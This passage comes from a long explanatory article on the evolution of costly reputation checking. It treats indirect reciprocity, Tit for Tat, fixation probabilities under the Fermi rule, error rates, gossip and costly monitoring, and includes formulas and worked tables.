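Checkers also need to be more common to beat defectors. Without cooperators, they out-earn defectors only if their share z exceeds (c + 2k)/(b + k), or 36%, compared with 8.3% for Tit for Tat. This is because a bad donor becomes good by refusing a bad recipient. When almost everyone defects, about half the defectors are in good standing at any time, and checkers waste help on them.

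**Stern judging.** This rule makes checking worthwhile at a much lower share of defectors, because a cooperator who helps a bad recipient becomes bad too. Checkers then refuse the cooperator, who loses help as well as wasting it. Checking pays when

y(bz + c) > k(z + 2y).

With the same numbers, the mixed point has only 0.9% defectors, along with 35% checkers and 64% cooperators. It is still unstable, because small areas of the state space around it grow over time. A village with no defectors has no bad recipients, so cooperators keep their good reputations and checkers decline at the same rate k. Stern judging makes checkers respond earlier to an invasion but gives them no advantage between invasions.

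**Image scoring.** Here there is no mixed point for any k above zero. Under this rule a checker who refuses a defector becomes bad, and so a checker is good only if its last recipient was good. The share of checkers who are good is therefore g itself, and

g = x + zg, which gives g = x/(x + y).

This is the share of cooperators among the villagers who do not check. A checker therefore gives and receives help as often as the average non-checker does, so its payoff is the non-checkers' average payoff minus k.

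The ratio z/(1 − z) therefore shrinks at rate k whether defectors are rare or common. Brandt and Sigmund found that the checkers' share stays constant in this case when checking is free; a cost makes it decline. If 60% of a village are checkers and k = 0.05, their share falls to a third of the village after about 22 units of time. Once it is below c/b, which is a third when b = 3 and c = 1, defectors earn more than cooperators and go on to take over the village. The checkers never recover, because they always earn k less than the average of the villagers who do not check.

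### Would fines, cleverer strategies or newcomers help?

Fines do not sustain paid checking in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026). Checkers in this model help partners with a good record and pay to fine those with a bad one. They also fine unconditional cooperators, who count as bad as long as there are any defectors. Any positive checking cost k still makes universal defection the only lasting outcome, because once the defectors have gone, cooperators keep good records, avoid fines and earn k more than the checkers.

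Suppose a fine lowers the target's payoff by 1.5 and the checker's by 0.5, with b = 3 and c = 1. Checkers then need to make up 12.5% of the population to overcome defectors when checking is free, and 13.75% when k = 0.05. Although fines hurt defectors, they raise the share of checkers needed because a small group of checkers loses so much by imposing them.

Sasaki and Uchida get a different result by adding a second habit, paying it forward. A player who received help in the last round helps the next partner whatever that partner's record, and only players who received no help consult the record. When nearly everyone follows this strategy, nearly everyone has just been helped, so a defector can get help almost every time. Defectors can therefore always invade. But as they multiply, fewer players have just been helped, more players consult the record, and defectors are refused more often.

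Without fines, such checkers out-earn defectors when

bz(1 − z) − cz(2 − z) > k.

When cooperation gives a benefit of b = 3 at a cost of c = 1, and a check costs k = 0.05, checking is worthwhile if checkers make up between 5.6% and 44.4% of the population. Checkers must exceed the lower share to spread, and they then settle at the upper one, a stable mixture in which more than half the population defects. If k exceeds 0.125, this mixture disappears.

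Unconditional cooperators cannot enter this mixture, because the strict rule treats them like defectors and they also pay c. Sasaki and Uchida call defectors "evolutionary shields" for this reason. Average earnings in the mixture are about 0.59 per round, compared with 2 if everyone helped without checking. Adding the fines from the last example raises the share of checkers to 67% and average earnings to about 1.01. The result depends heavily on the strict rule, because unconditional cooperators with good reputations would receive, without paying to check, the help that keeps checkers ahead of defectors.

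Considering only three strategies might also leave out a better kind of checker. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) allows any strategy that a machine with a finite number of states can play, and charges k for each state. Unconditional cooperation and defection need one state each, and Tit for Tat needs two. The paper proves that for every w and every positive k, defection has a uniform invasion barrier, a single positive share below which no mutant can invade.

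They also prove that no strategy that begins by helping is even neutrally stable. In a population of Tit for Tat players, nobody refuses to help, so the state that handles refusals is never used, and a mutant without it saves k. A strategy can resist such mutants only if it uses all its states when it plays against itself.

One such strategy refuses in the opening round and then helps. If its partner refuses while it is helping, it refuses in the next round and then helps again, whatever the partner does in that round. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, it earns 1.8 per round against itself before costs. An unconditional cooperator earns 1.7 against it, because the cooperator wastes help in the opening round, and a defector earns 1.42. The opening refusal therefore lets the strategy resist both if the extra state costs less than 0.1.

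But this strategy can be replaced by one that refuses in the opening round and then helps no matter what. The two need the same number of states and behave the same way among their own kind, and neither has an advantage over the other. The unconditional helper can spread by neutral drift, and once it is common, defectors can exploit it. Van Veelen and Garcia show that every cooperative strategy that is neutrally stable in their model has the same weakness.

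The replicator equation allows no stable cycle with three strategies, but Toupo and colleagues found such cycles when they let a small fraction of one type's offspring switch to another type. For some combinations of the switching rate and the checking cost, the population moves from near-universal defection to Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation and back indefinitely, with substantial cooperation along the way.

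Any one of the six possible one-way switches is enough to produce a cycle. Even switches from Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation can work, although they push the population in the direction that imitation already takes it. If the cost and the switching rate are too high, defectors still win from almost any start. Even when the cycle exists, the population's starting mixture determines whether it cycles or ends in universal defection.

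## What changes in a finite population where copying is partly random?

The replicator equation does not account for chance. In a village of 100, a single newcomer can start a habit that spreads and makes everyone poorer, and a useful habit may disappear when the last person who has it moves away. Strategies that earn less sometimes take over, so it matters how often this happens.

### The Fermi rule

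Most models of small populations use the Fermi rule, the S-shaped copying rule that came up earlier because the replicator equation does not follow from it. Two players meet at random, and one of them copies the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the other player's payoff minus the player's own. The number β is the selection strength. When β is 0, payoffs don't matter and the player in effect tosses a coin. When β is very large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never someone who earns less. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* brought the formula into this field from statistical mechanics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature, so that one rule could cover everything from random drift to strict imitation.

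With k = 0.25 and β = 0.1, a checker who compares payoffs with an unconditional cooperator copies the cooperator 50.6% of the time, while a cooperator making the same comparison copies the checker 49.4% of the time.

The effect of a given β depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten only speeds up the replicator dynamics, but under the Fermi rule it is equivalent to multiplying β by ten, which can change which strategy does best. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, apply the rule to average payoffs per round, as do the calculations below.

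### The odds that one cooperator replaces every checker

A village of N people has one unconditional cooperator, and the rest are checkers. With no defectors, cooperators earn k more than checkers in any mixture of the two.

Suppose there are now i cooperators. Their number changes only when a cooperator and a checker compare payoffs and one copies the other. The chance of losing a cooperator, divided by the chance of gaining one, is

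[1 / (1 + e^(βk))] / [1 / (1 + e^(−βk))] = e^(−βk).

Call this ratio γ, and let φ(i) be the chance that i cooperators eventually take over the village. The next change leads to i + 1 or i − 1 cooperators, and a loss is γ times as likely as a gain, so

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each extra cooperator therefore adds γ times as much to the chance of success as the one before. With no cooperators the chance is 0 and with N it is 1, so the N increments φ(1), γφ(1), γ²φ(1) and so on add up to 1. This gives

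φ(1) = 1 / (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = (1 − e^(−βk)) / (1 − e^(−βkN)).

This is the cooperator's fixation probability, the chance that one mutant's strategy spreads to the whole population.

For N = 100, β = 0.1 and k = 0.25, a single cooperator among 99 checkers has a chance of about 0.027 of taking over the population. A mutant that earned the same as the residents would have a chance of 1/N, or 0.01, because everyone's strategy would be equally likely to be the one that lasts. A single checker among 99 cooperators earns k less than they do, and its chance is about 0.002. So a preference of 50.6% to 49.4% in each comparison makes the cooperator about twelve times as likely to take over as the checker.

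*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that, under the Fermi rule, a constant payoff gap is equivalent to a fixed difference in fitness. Here the cooperator's relative fitness is e^0.025, an advantage of about 2.5%.

The effect of the checking cost k depends on the product βkN. When βkN is well below 1, the cost has almost no effect and the cooperator's chance is close to 1/N. The chance is close to βk when βkN is well above 1, regardless of population size. With β = 0.1, a cost of 0.05 has a weak effect in a population of 100 (βkN = 0.5) and a strong one in a population of 10,000 (βkN = 50).

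### Six possible takeovers

With three strategies, there are six possible pairings of a mutant with a uniform population. The table gives the chance that the mutant's strategy takes over in each pairing, for the running example (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9) with N = 100 and β = 0.1.

| Lone mutant | Residents | k = 0.05 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Checkers | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Checker | Cooperators | 0.8% | 0.2% |
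| Defector | Cooperators | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Cooperator | Defectors | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| Checker | Defectors | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Defector | Checkers | 0.002% | 0.007% |

When k = 0.25, checkers in a village of defectors earn less than the defectors until there are 21 checkers. Under the replicator equation, a smaller group would always die out. Surprisingly, when copying is partly random, a lone checker takes over the village 1.5% of the time, more often than a neutral mutant would.

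The reason is that a few checkers can multiply by luck, and once past the threshold they have an advantage that keeps growing. *Universality of weak selection* gives a simple test for whether the later advantage makes up for the early loss. Suppose that mutants, when there are i of them, earn ui + v more than residents. If selection is weak, *Universality of weak selection* (2010) shows, a lone mutant has a better chance than a neutral one when

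Nu + u + 3v > 0.

In a large population, the condition requires a break-even share below one third. For checkers among 100 defectors, it holds when k is below about 0.49. A cost that would keep checkers out of an infinite population forever may therefore only delay them in a small one.

### Jumping from one uniform village to another

Once everyone in a village uses the same strategy, copying alone can't bring back a lost one, because nobody is left to copy it from. So a finite model needs mutation, also called exploration, in which a player occasionally tries a strategy at random.

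If mutation is rare enough, each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one arrives. The village is then nearly always in one of three uniform states, and the takeover chances determine how often it moves between them. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, use this approximation in a model where Tit for Tat pays a monitoring cost in every round, and note that it stays useful even when mutation is not extremely rare. The approximation works less well when two strategies can coexist stably, like the hawks and doves, because one may then take an enormous time to replace the other. No two of the three strategies here coexist stably.

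Write ρ(A→B) for the chance that a single B-player takes over a population of A-players, with C, D and T for cooperators, defectors and checkers. Over a long period, the time spent with everyone checking is proportional to

ρ(C→T)ρ(D→T) + ρ(C→D)ρ(D→T) + ρ(D→C)ρ(C→T).

Each product covers one way for the village to reach universal checking from the other two states. Either both lead there directly, or cooperation leads there through defection, or defection leads there through cooperation. Swapping the letters gives the weights for the other two states, and dividing each weight by the total gives the share of time the village spends in that state. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) uses this formula, which comes from earlier work by Fudenberg and Imhof. The formula gives the following shares for the takeover chances above and for those with free checking.

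| Cost of checking | All checkers | All cooperators | All defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| k = 0.05 | 62% | 7% | 30% |
| k = 0.25 | 33% | 9% | 59% |

At k = 0.05, almost every starting mixture evolves to universal defection under the replicator equation, but this village spends 62% of its time with everyone checking.

### Why the commonest strategy need not be stable

Universal defection is still the only evolutionarily stable state in this village. But the test for evolutionary stability does not measure how long a finite population takes to leave each state by chance, which determines the share of time it spends in each.

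Those waiting times can be estimated for k = 0.05 by assuming that a mutant is equally likely to be either of the other two types. A village of checkers lasts through about 158 mutants before one takes over, nearly always a cooperator. Checkers lose to cooperators slowly because a cooperator gains only 0.05 per round by not checking. A village of cooperators lasts through only about 19 mutants, because a defector among them gains a little over 1 per round. A village of defectors lasts through about 83 before one takes over, nearly always a checker.

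Defectors therefore help the checkers. Without defectors, the village would alternate between checking and unconditional cooperation, and when k = 0.25 it would spend 92% of its time with cooperators and 8% with checkers. Adding defectors raises the checkers' share to 33%, because checkers can hardly ever replace cooperators directly, but defectors can, and checkers can then replace the defectors.

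Van Veelen and Garcia found a similar way out of full defection in their much larger set of strategies. Defection has an invasion barrier there for every positive complexity cost, but they show that when costs are small enough, a population can leave it through a chain of almost neutral mutants. Each mutant has a payoff so close to the residents' that it can take over by chance.

### When Tit for Tat takes up all the time

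The best-known result of this kind comes from a 2005 paper by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, from which Brandt and Sigmund took the costly Tit for Tat they analysed. The paper studies how that strategy competes with unconditional cooperators and defectors in a finite population.

They use a Moran process rather than the Fermi rule. One individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness is a fixed baseline plus the payoff from the game, so a high baseline makes selection weak. Occasionally the offspring mutates to another strategy. Reproduction may be genetic, or it may represent people copying the habits of successful people.

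Defection is the only strictly stable strategy in this game, yet Imhof and colleagues found that the population's average composition over its cycles can be entirely Tit for Tat. According to Brandt and Sigmund, for the population to spend most of its time playing Tit for Tat, it must be large enough, the games must have enough rounds, and mutation must be rare enough.

The Fermi rule gives a way to see why these conditions work together. Suppose that a checker pays a one-off cost for each partner. As games get longer, the cost per round shrinks towards zero, so a cooperator among checkers becomes a neutral mutant with a chance of 1/N. A checker among defectors loses only in the opening round, which also matters less and less. Its chance of taking over is then roughly

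√(2β(b − c) / (πN)),

which falls as the population grows, but only in proportion to 1/√N. A defector's chance among cooperators is about 1 − e^(−βc), whatever the population size. So if the population is 100 times as large, a spell of checking lasts through 100 times as many mutants, a spell of defection through ten times as many, and a spell of unconditional cooperation through no more than before. In a large enough population, checking takes up nearly all the time.

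But the number of rounds has to grow with the population. The table shows the shares of time for a one-off cost of 0.5 per partner, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1 as before.

| Population | Average rounds | All checkers | All defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 62% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 88% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 96% | 4% |

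If games stay at ten rounds, checkers do worse in a larger population. They must make up about 8% of a population of defectors to break even. Random copying can produce the eight checkers needed in a village of 100, but a town of 10,000 needs more than 800, and checkers earn less than defectors until they reach that number. The chance of reaching it falls exponentially with population size, and the population ends up consisting of defectors nearly all the time, as it does under the replicator equation.

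This limits how much the 2005 result helps costly checking. A checker who pays once per partner, perhaps by learning a rule or asking around at the start, can benefit from long relationships. If the checker pays in every round, the cost per round never shrinks, so the share of checkers needed to break even among defectors stays above k/(b − c) however long the game lasts, and in a large enough population defection prevails again.

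According to Brandt and Sigmund, Imhof and colleagues also found a stable cycle when they added mutation to the equations for an infinite population, as Toupo and colleagues did later. So constant mutation is enough to keep checkers from going extinct, but only the chance events of a finite population explain how they can be so common.

### Errors instead of a cost

Brandt and Sigmund asked in 2005 whether the result would survive if Tit for Tat paid nothing but players sometimes made mistakes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found in 2007 that it would not. They used the same kind of process for infinitely long games in which every player occasionally does the opposite of what it intends. They called a strategy "selected" if the share of time the population spends at it approaches 100% as mutation becomes rare and the population grows.

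With only Tit for Tat and defectors, Imhof and colleagues found that Tit for Tat is selected whenever b is larger than c. When they added unconditional cooperators, defection was selected instead. The reason is again each strategy's chance of taking over. In an endless game, one mistake between two Tit for Tat players sets off retaliation that only another mistake can end, so on average they earn half of what they would with steady cooperation. An unconditional cooperator does much better among them, and its chance of taking over stays above a fixed minimum however large the population is. The same holds for a defector among cooperators. But a Tit for Tat player among defectors loses slightly at first, and its chance of taking over falls exponentially as the population grows, so only defection lasts in a large population.

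They then added a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It recovers from mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators, so they cannot spread by random drift. With all four strategies present, win-stay, lose-shift is selected if b is more than 2c, and defection if b is less. Tit for Tat is never selected, but it breaks up populations of defectors, which helps win-stay, lose-shift spread. Without Tit for Tat, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is at least 3c.

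In calculations for a population of 10,000 with c = 1, the results depend heavily on which strategies are included. At b = 2, defectors held the population 92% of the time among the four strategies. Adding a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, which helps one time in ten after a refusal, cut the defectors' share to 30% and gave the newcomer 67%. A version that forgives half the time got only 6%, and defectors kept 89%. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes three principles for choosing the list, the first being that the strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. Results for three strategies, including the 62% above, therefore apply only to a contest among those three.

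### How strongly people copy, and how often they experiment

Selection strength can change the outcome as much as the cost of checking does. The next table varies β, with N = 100, k = 0.05 and ten rounds on average.

| Selection strength | All checkers | All cooperators | All defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| β = 0.1 | 62% | 7% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 36% | 3% | 61% |

As β approaches zero, the village spends a third of its time with each strategy, because payoffs no longer affect copying. Checkers do best at an intermediate β, where villagers notice the large payoff gaps that ruin cooperators among defectors but mostly overlook the small saving from not checking. At β = 1 they notice the small saving too, and a cooperator's chance of replacing a village of checkers rises from 1.3% to 4.9%. A checker's chance among defectors hardly changes (2.4% against 2.9%), because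 stronger selection makes its early losses more dangerous and its later gains more secure.

Win-stay, lose-shift is just as sensitive to the strength of selection. Imhof and colleagues found that, against defectors alone, it needs b to be more than 3c to win when selection is weak and more than about 3.6c when selection is strong. At b = 3.3c, it would therefore win under weak selection but lose under strong selection.

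The exact copying rule matters less under weak selection. When β is small, the Fermi probability is approximately one half plus β/4 times the payoff difference. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) compares four updating rules in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with costly Tit for Tat, and finds that the Fermi rule then has the same form as a rule based on proportional differences. Under stronger selection, a larger payoff gap beyond some point adds almost nothing to the Fermi probability, which can't exceed 1, whereas the effect in the replicator equation stays proportional to the gap.

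The other choice is the mutation rate. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, calculated how rare mutation has to be for a population to spend most of its time near uniform states. If payoffs have no effect and each of d strategies mutates to each other one at rate u, the dividing line is

u = 1 / (N + d).

For three strategies, the threshold mutation rate is about 1% in a population of 100 and 0.01% in a population of 10,000. The population usually has a single strategy below the threshold and a mixture above it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with 50 players and a mutation rate below the threshold, Traulsen and colleagues found that the population was most often all defectors, with a smaller peak at all cooperators. With 10,000 players, the mutation rate was above the threshold, and the population stayed near a mixture with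 about 14% cooperators.

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) argues that the mutation rate affects whether cooperation evolves at all, as well as how long a population takes to settle. People presumably try new habits at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of their town. If so, the assumption of rare mutation, on which the method of jumps between uniform states relies, is hardest to justify in large populations, which are also the ones that could spend all their time playing Tit for Tat.

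## Can mistakes make checking pay when there are no defectors?

People who mean to help sometimes fail because they forget, fall ill or have nothing left to give, and a neighbour who sees this can't tell it from a refusal. So some villagers have a bad record even where everyone means well. A checker refuses to help them and saves the cost of helping, which gives checking some value even when there are no defectors.

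Let e be the probability that an intended act of help fails, and let exp be the exponential function. The donor loses nothing when an attempt fails, and a refusal never turns into help by accident. Most models of indirect reciprocity assume this, and Brandt and Sigmund think it fits everyday experience. If 5% of partners have a bad record, refusing them saves a checker about 0.05c per round. A check with a higher cost than this must have some other advantage to be worthwhile.

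### Tit for Tat between partners who slip up

With a fixed partner, the checker's refusals provoke refusals in return. Brandt and Sigmund's formulas give these average payoffs per round for b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and e = 0.05, before any checking cost:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Checker | 1.94 | 1.31 |

A checker paired with a cooperator does slightly better than a cooperator would, because it skips a donation after each of its partner's failed attempts to help. Two checkers do badly together because they take turns refusing after one failed attempt, and neither helps again after another.

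Rare checkers therefore gain on cooperators and common ones lose, as hawks and doves do. Without defectors, the village settles at

z = c(1 − θ) / ((b − c)θ), with θ = w(1 − e),

which is 8.5% checkers here. Mistakes replace the line of equilibria between checkers and cooperators with a single stable point.

The mixture of cooperators and checkers is stable only while defectors stay away. Cooperators need about 39% checkers around them to out-earn defectors, so a defector who arrives when only 8.5% are checkers earns about 0.74 more per round than everyone else. Brandt and Sigmund show that defectors then take over if the checkers' share is below 8.5%, while above it the three shares cycle indefinitely around 42% cooperators, 19% defectors and 39% checkers, which are also their long-run averages. With 1% mistakes instead of 5%, defectors average only about 5%.

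These circles neither shrink nor grow, so nothing pulls the village back after a disturbance. Brandt and Sigmund conclude that small random shocks will eventually carry it into the region where defectors win.

They did not combine mistakes with a checking cost, so the following results are new calculations from their payoffs. Checkers can enter a village of cooperators only if the checking cost k is less than cwe(1 − e), which is 0.043 here, so a cost of 0.05 is too high.

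Any cost also makes the circles grow. On the same map as for Tit for Tat without mistakes, small areas grow at a rate proportional to

z[(1 − w)y − wex].

This expression is zero at the mixed point when checking is free. A cost k moves the mixed point towards more defectors, because checkers need them to make up for k, and the expression becomes positive. With k = 0.05, the mixed point has 25% defectors and 36% cooperators. Each circuit near this point takes about 24 units of time and increases the distance from it by about 60%. As in the village without mistakes, the swings grow until defectors take over.

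### Image scoring and forgiveness

When partners change every round, image scoring fares no better. A checker in Brandt and Sigmund's model helps a fraction of the people it meets, and its advantage over a defector is that same fraction of a cooperator's advantage. So a free checker always earns something between what cooperators and defectors earn. All three are level when

z = c / (wbq(1 − e)),

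where q is again the chance of knowing a recipient's record. With q = 1 and the usual numbers, that is 39%. Any mixture with this share of checkers is an equilibrium, including one without defectors. But the population can wander along this line of equilibria, towards more defectors, until a small loss of checkers lets defectors win.

A checking cost k breaks this balance too, because checkers then earn k less than the others at every point on the line. Without defectors, checkers and cooperators can still find a balance if k is below ce(1 − e), or 0.0475, but only with fewer than 39% checkers. At k = 0.01, the balance has 33% checkers. Defectors earn more than both types in such a mixture, so it lasts only until a defector appears.

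Brandt and Sigmund mention two variants in which the mixture does recover from small disturbances. In one, everyone starts together and plays a fixed number of rounds. In the other, players learn about more people as they get older.

Berger and Grüne instead change how much information checkers get. If checkers look at a single past act, cooperation in a population of image scorers collapses completely, because one failure makes someone look bad, whoever refuses that person looks bad too, and so on. If checkers see two randomly chosen past acts and refuse only people who refused both times, a single slip does no harm. With 5% mistakes, these tolerant checkers help each other about 94.7% of the time, and they meet Berger and Grüne's conditions for an ESS if c/b is between about 0.10 and 0.19. Berger and Grüne consider rivals with other thresholds, including unconditional cooperators and defectors,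 but acknowledge that someone who helps at random, at the same overall rate, could still drift in.

They also point out that strict stability survives a small observation cost, but in this example the cost must be very small. Checkers gain from checking only when they refuse a partner, and the forgiveness that keeps cooperation going makes refusals rare. They refuse only about one partner in 360, so checking saves them little, and they can resist unconditional cooperators only if k is below about 0.0013c.

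### How much can a check cost under better rules?

Under simple standing and stern judging, checkers can refuse bad recipients without losing their good name. Sasaki and colleagues work out how many people are in good standing when everyone checks and mistakes happen. A donor who meets a good recipient (probability g) stays good if the help succeeds. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses and is good. So

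g = (1 − e)g + (1 − g), which gives g = 1/(1 + e).

With 5% mistakes, 95.2% of villagers have good reputations at any time. The ceilings below are newly calculated from these reputations. Each is the highest k at which a village of checkers resists a particular newcomer, assuming that rounds go on indefinitely and everyone reads the same list.

**An unconditional cooperator under simple standing** keeps the same reputation as a checker, because helping a bad person counts as good. The only difference is that the cooperator also helps the bad e/(1 + e) of the village, at a cost of c(1 − e) each time. Checkers resist if

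k < ce(1 − e)/(1 + e).

**An unconditional cooperator under stern judging** also becomes bad whenever it successfully helps a bad person. This makes it less likely to be in good standing by e(1 − e)/(1 + e), and each lost good standing costs it b(1 − e) in help. Adding this to the wasted donations gives

k < (c + b(1 − e)) · e(1 − e)/(1 + e).

**A defector** is good only after refusing a bad recipient, so it is good e/(1 + e) of the time under either rule. Checkers resist if

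k < (1 − e)(b(1 − e) − c)/(1 + e).

The factor 1 − e appears in all three because failures of this kind are equivalent to multiplying both b and c by 1 − e and adjusting the assessment rule, a general result from Glynatsi and colleagues.

| Share of help that fails | Ceiling against cooperators, simple standing | Ceiling against cooperators, stern judging | Ceiling against defectors, either rule |
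|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.039 | 1.93 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, the newcomer that most threatens a population of checkers is the cooperator who does not check, by a wide margin at realistic error rates. Under simple standing, when mistakes are rare, checking is stable if its cost is below a ceiling close to ce, where e is the share of help that fails by mistake. If one attempt in a hundred fails, a check can therefore cost up to about a hundredth of what helping costs. The ceiling rises with the error rate until it peaks at about 0.17c, when 41% of help fails.

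These ceilings all assume that nobody can read the list without paying. Sasaki and colleagues show that in their basic model an evader, who reads it without paying, earns k more than a checker for any k.

### What happens on either side of the ceiling

When k is below the ceiling, checkers gain on cooperators under simple standing, whereas they slowly decline when nobody makes mistakes. The share of villagers in good standing is the same for any mixture of checkers and cooperators, so the checkers' advantage is the same too. With k = 0.02, they gain at a rate of 0.045 − 0.02 = 0.025 instead of losing at 0.02. Defectors only increase what a check saves, so the cooperators die out. Checkers then beat defectors if they make up more than about 36% of the two.

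At k = 0.05, just above the ceiling, mistakes make the checkers' decline ten times slower and lower the share of defectors needed for checking to break even from 5.3% to 0.6%. But the mixed point is still unstable, so the village swings further and further from it.

Stern judging leads to a different result, because mistakes do much more damage to the reputations of unconditional cooperators. Suppose that nobody checks but someone keeps the list. Whenever an attempt to help a good person fails, the donor becomes bad. Whoever helps that donor becomes bad as well, and so does whoever helps the helper. The share in good standing satisfies

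g = (1 − e)g + e(1 − g),

and the only solution is one half, however rare mistakes are. A lone checker in this village saves almost half of its donations, worth 0.475 per round with 5% mistakes. As checkers become more common, fewer people are bad, and the advantage of checking falls from 0.475 to the 0.17 in the table.

Checkers' advantage over cooperators shrinks as checkers spread, so the two can coexist. If k is between 0.17 and 0.475, they settle into a mixture where both earn the same. Keeping defectors out takes about 44% checkers, and most of these mixtures have fewer. But if k is between 0.17 and about 0.21, the mixture also resists defectors.

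At k = 0.2, for example, about half the villagers check and half help without checking. Both types earn 1.72 per round, while a defector who joins them earns 1.54. After any small change, the population returns to this mix. Costly checking lasts alongside unconditional cooperation here, with no defectors present, because people sometimes fail to do what they intended. This happens only in a narrow range of costs, and it depends on a strict rule that everyone applies to the same list.

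### When people form their own opinions

In real villages, people often disagree about who is good. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show how much this disagreement matters. In their simplest case, exactly one person sees each act and updates one private opinion, so Alice's opinion of Bob is statistically independent of Charlie's.

Suppose Charlie sees Alice deciding whether to help Bob. Alice would like to refuse Bob only if Charlie thinks badly of him, because then Charlie would approve. But her own opinion of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's. To Charlie, Alice seems to help and refuse at random, and all that matters for her reputation is how often she helps. If p is that frequency, a newcomer's payoff is

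(bP − c)p + a constant,

where P is how much an act of help raises the chance of receiving help later. This is a straight line. When bP is larger than c, always helping is best, and when it is smaller, never helping is best. If they happen to be equal, every p does equally well.

Murase and Hilbe tested this in simulations with 100 players and a 2% chance of misjudging an act. Under simple standing, stern judging, image scoring and a fourth rule called shunning, newcomers' results lay on the predicted lines, whether they helped at random or according to reputation.

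Someone who helps 70% of the time on the basis of private opinions earns 70% of an unconditional cooperator's payoff plus 30% of a defector's. The checking cost k comes off that average, so at least one of the cooperator and the defector earns k or more above the checker. Mistakes don't help, because although they still create partners with a bad record, refusing such a partner looks to most observers like refusing anyone else.

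Murase and Hilbe's proof applies to populations in which everyone starts with the same strategy. In earlier models, checkers who use simple standing can coexist with unconditional cooperators even when opinions are independent. Nobody knows whether such mixtures can resist a wider range of newcomers.

If opinions are correlated, refusing can benefit Alice again. Once she and Charlie have talked, if she thinks badly of Bob, Charlie probably does too, so he will probably excuse her refusal. Murase and Hilbe measure the correlation by comparing h, the chance that a randomly chosen villager thinks well of another, with the chance that Charlie thinks well of Bob given that Alice does. If the two are equal, opinions are independent, and if the second is 1, everyone agrees.

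They apply this to a gossip model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, in which pairs of people swap opinions after each round of observation. With an amount of gossip τ, the chance that Charlie thinks badly of Bob although Alice thinks well of him falls from 1 − h to (1 − h)exp(−τ). Their payoff formula also gives the highest checking cost k that checkers can bear, though they do not consider such a cost. The table shows new calculations of this limit for stern judging with b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% chance of misjudging an act.

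| Amount of gossip (τ) | Villagers who think well of each other | Highest k checkers can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 0.25 | 63% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 98% | 0.08 |

Without gossip, defectors out-earn checkers even when checking is free. Checkers begin to resist defectors when the amount of gossip, τ, reaches about 0.2. As gossip increases further, the highest checking cost at which they can resist rises and then falls, because gossip makes it safer to refuse help but also leaves fewer people to refuse. So people have less reason to pay for checking in a village that agrees almost perfectly about reputations than in one with a little disagreement. They are also richer in the village that agrees, because they help each other 98% of the time instead of 78%.

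Even when everyone watches every act, people using stern judging agree no more often than chance if each observer sometimes misjudges what they see. A single misjudgement gives two observers different opinions of Bob, and they then disagree about everyone who deals with him. Simple standing keeps opinions much closer together, but when errors are rare it resists unconditional cooperators only if b is less than about 2c, so it does not resist them at the usual b = 3c.

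Real populations may fall between sharing one list of reputations and keeping a separate list for every person. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, divide people into gossip groups whose members agree on everyone's reputation. They find that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of groups grows. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of keeping opinions aligned could limit the size of cooperative groups, and note that gossip may itself be costly, which their model leaves out.

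### Making mistakes on purpose

Economists have studied the same problem in repeated games between players who reason perfectly and choose each round whether to pay to see what the others did. A player who is certain that a partner will cooperate learns nothing by watching, so the player doesn't pay to watch, and the partner can then cheat safely. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, point out that this defeats the trigger strategy, in which players cooperate until they see someone defect and then defect forever. Nobody watches in the first round, so a defection in that round goes unseen and unpunished.

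Economists solve this problem by constructing equilibria in which players occasionally choose not to cooperate, at moments their partners can't predict, so that there is something to monitor.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, divide time into long segments. In each segment, a player secretly picks a moment not to cooperate, and the player's monitor secretly picks a moment to watch. At the end, both simultaneously announce the moments they chose and what happened. If the announcements conflict, the players punish both, since nobody can tell which one cheated. A monitor who guesses instead of watching may be wrong, and a player who fails to cooperate more often than agreed may be seen.

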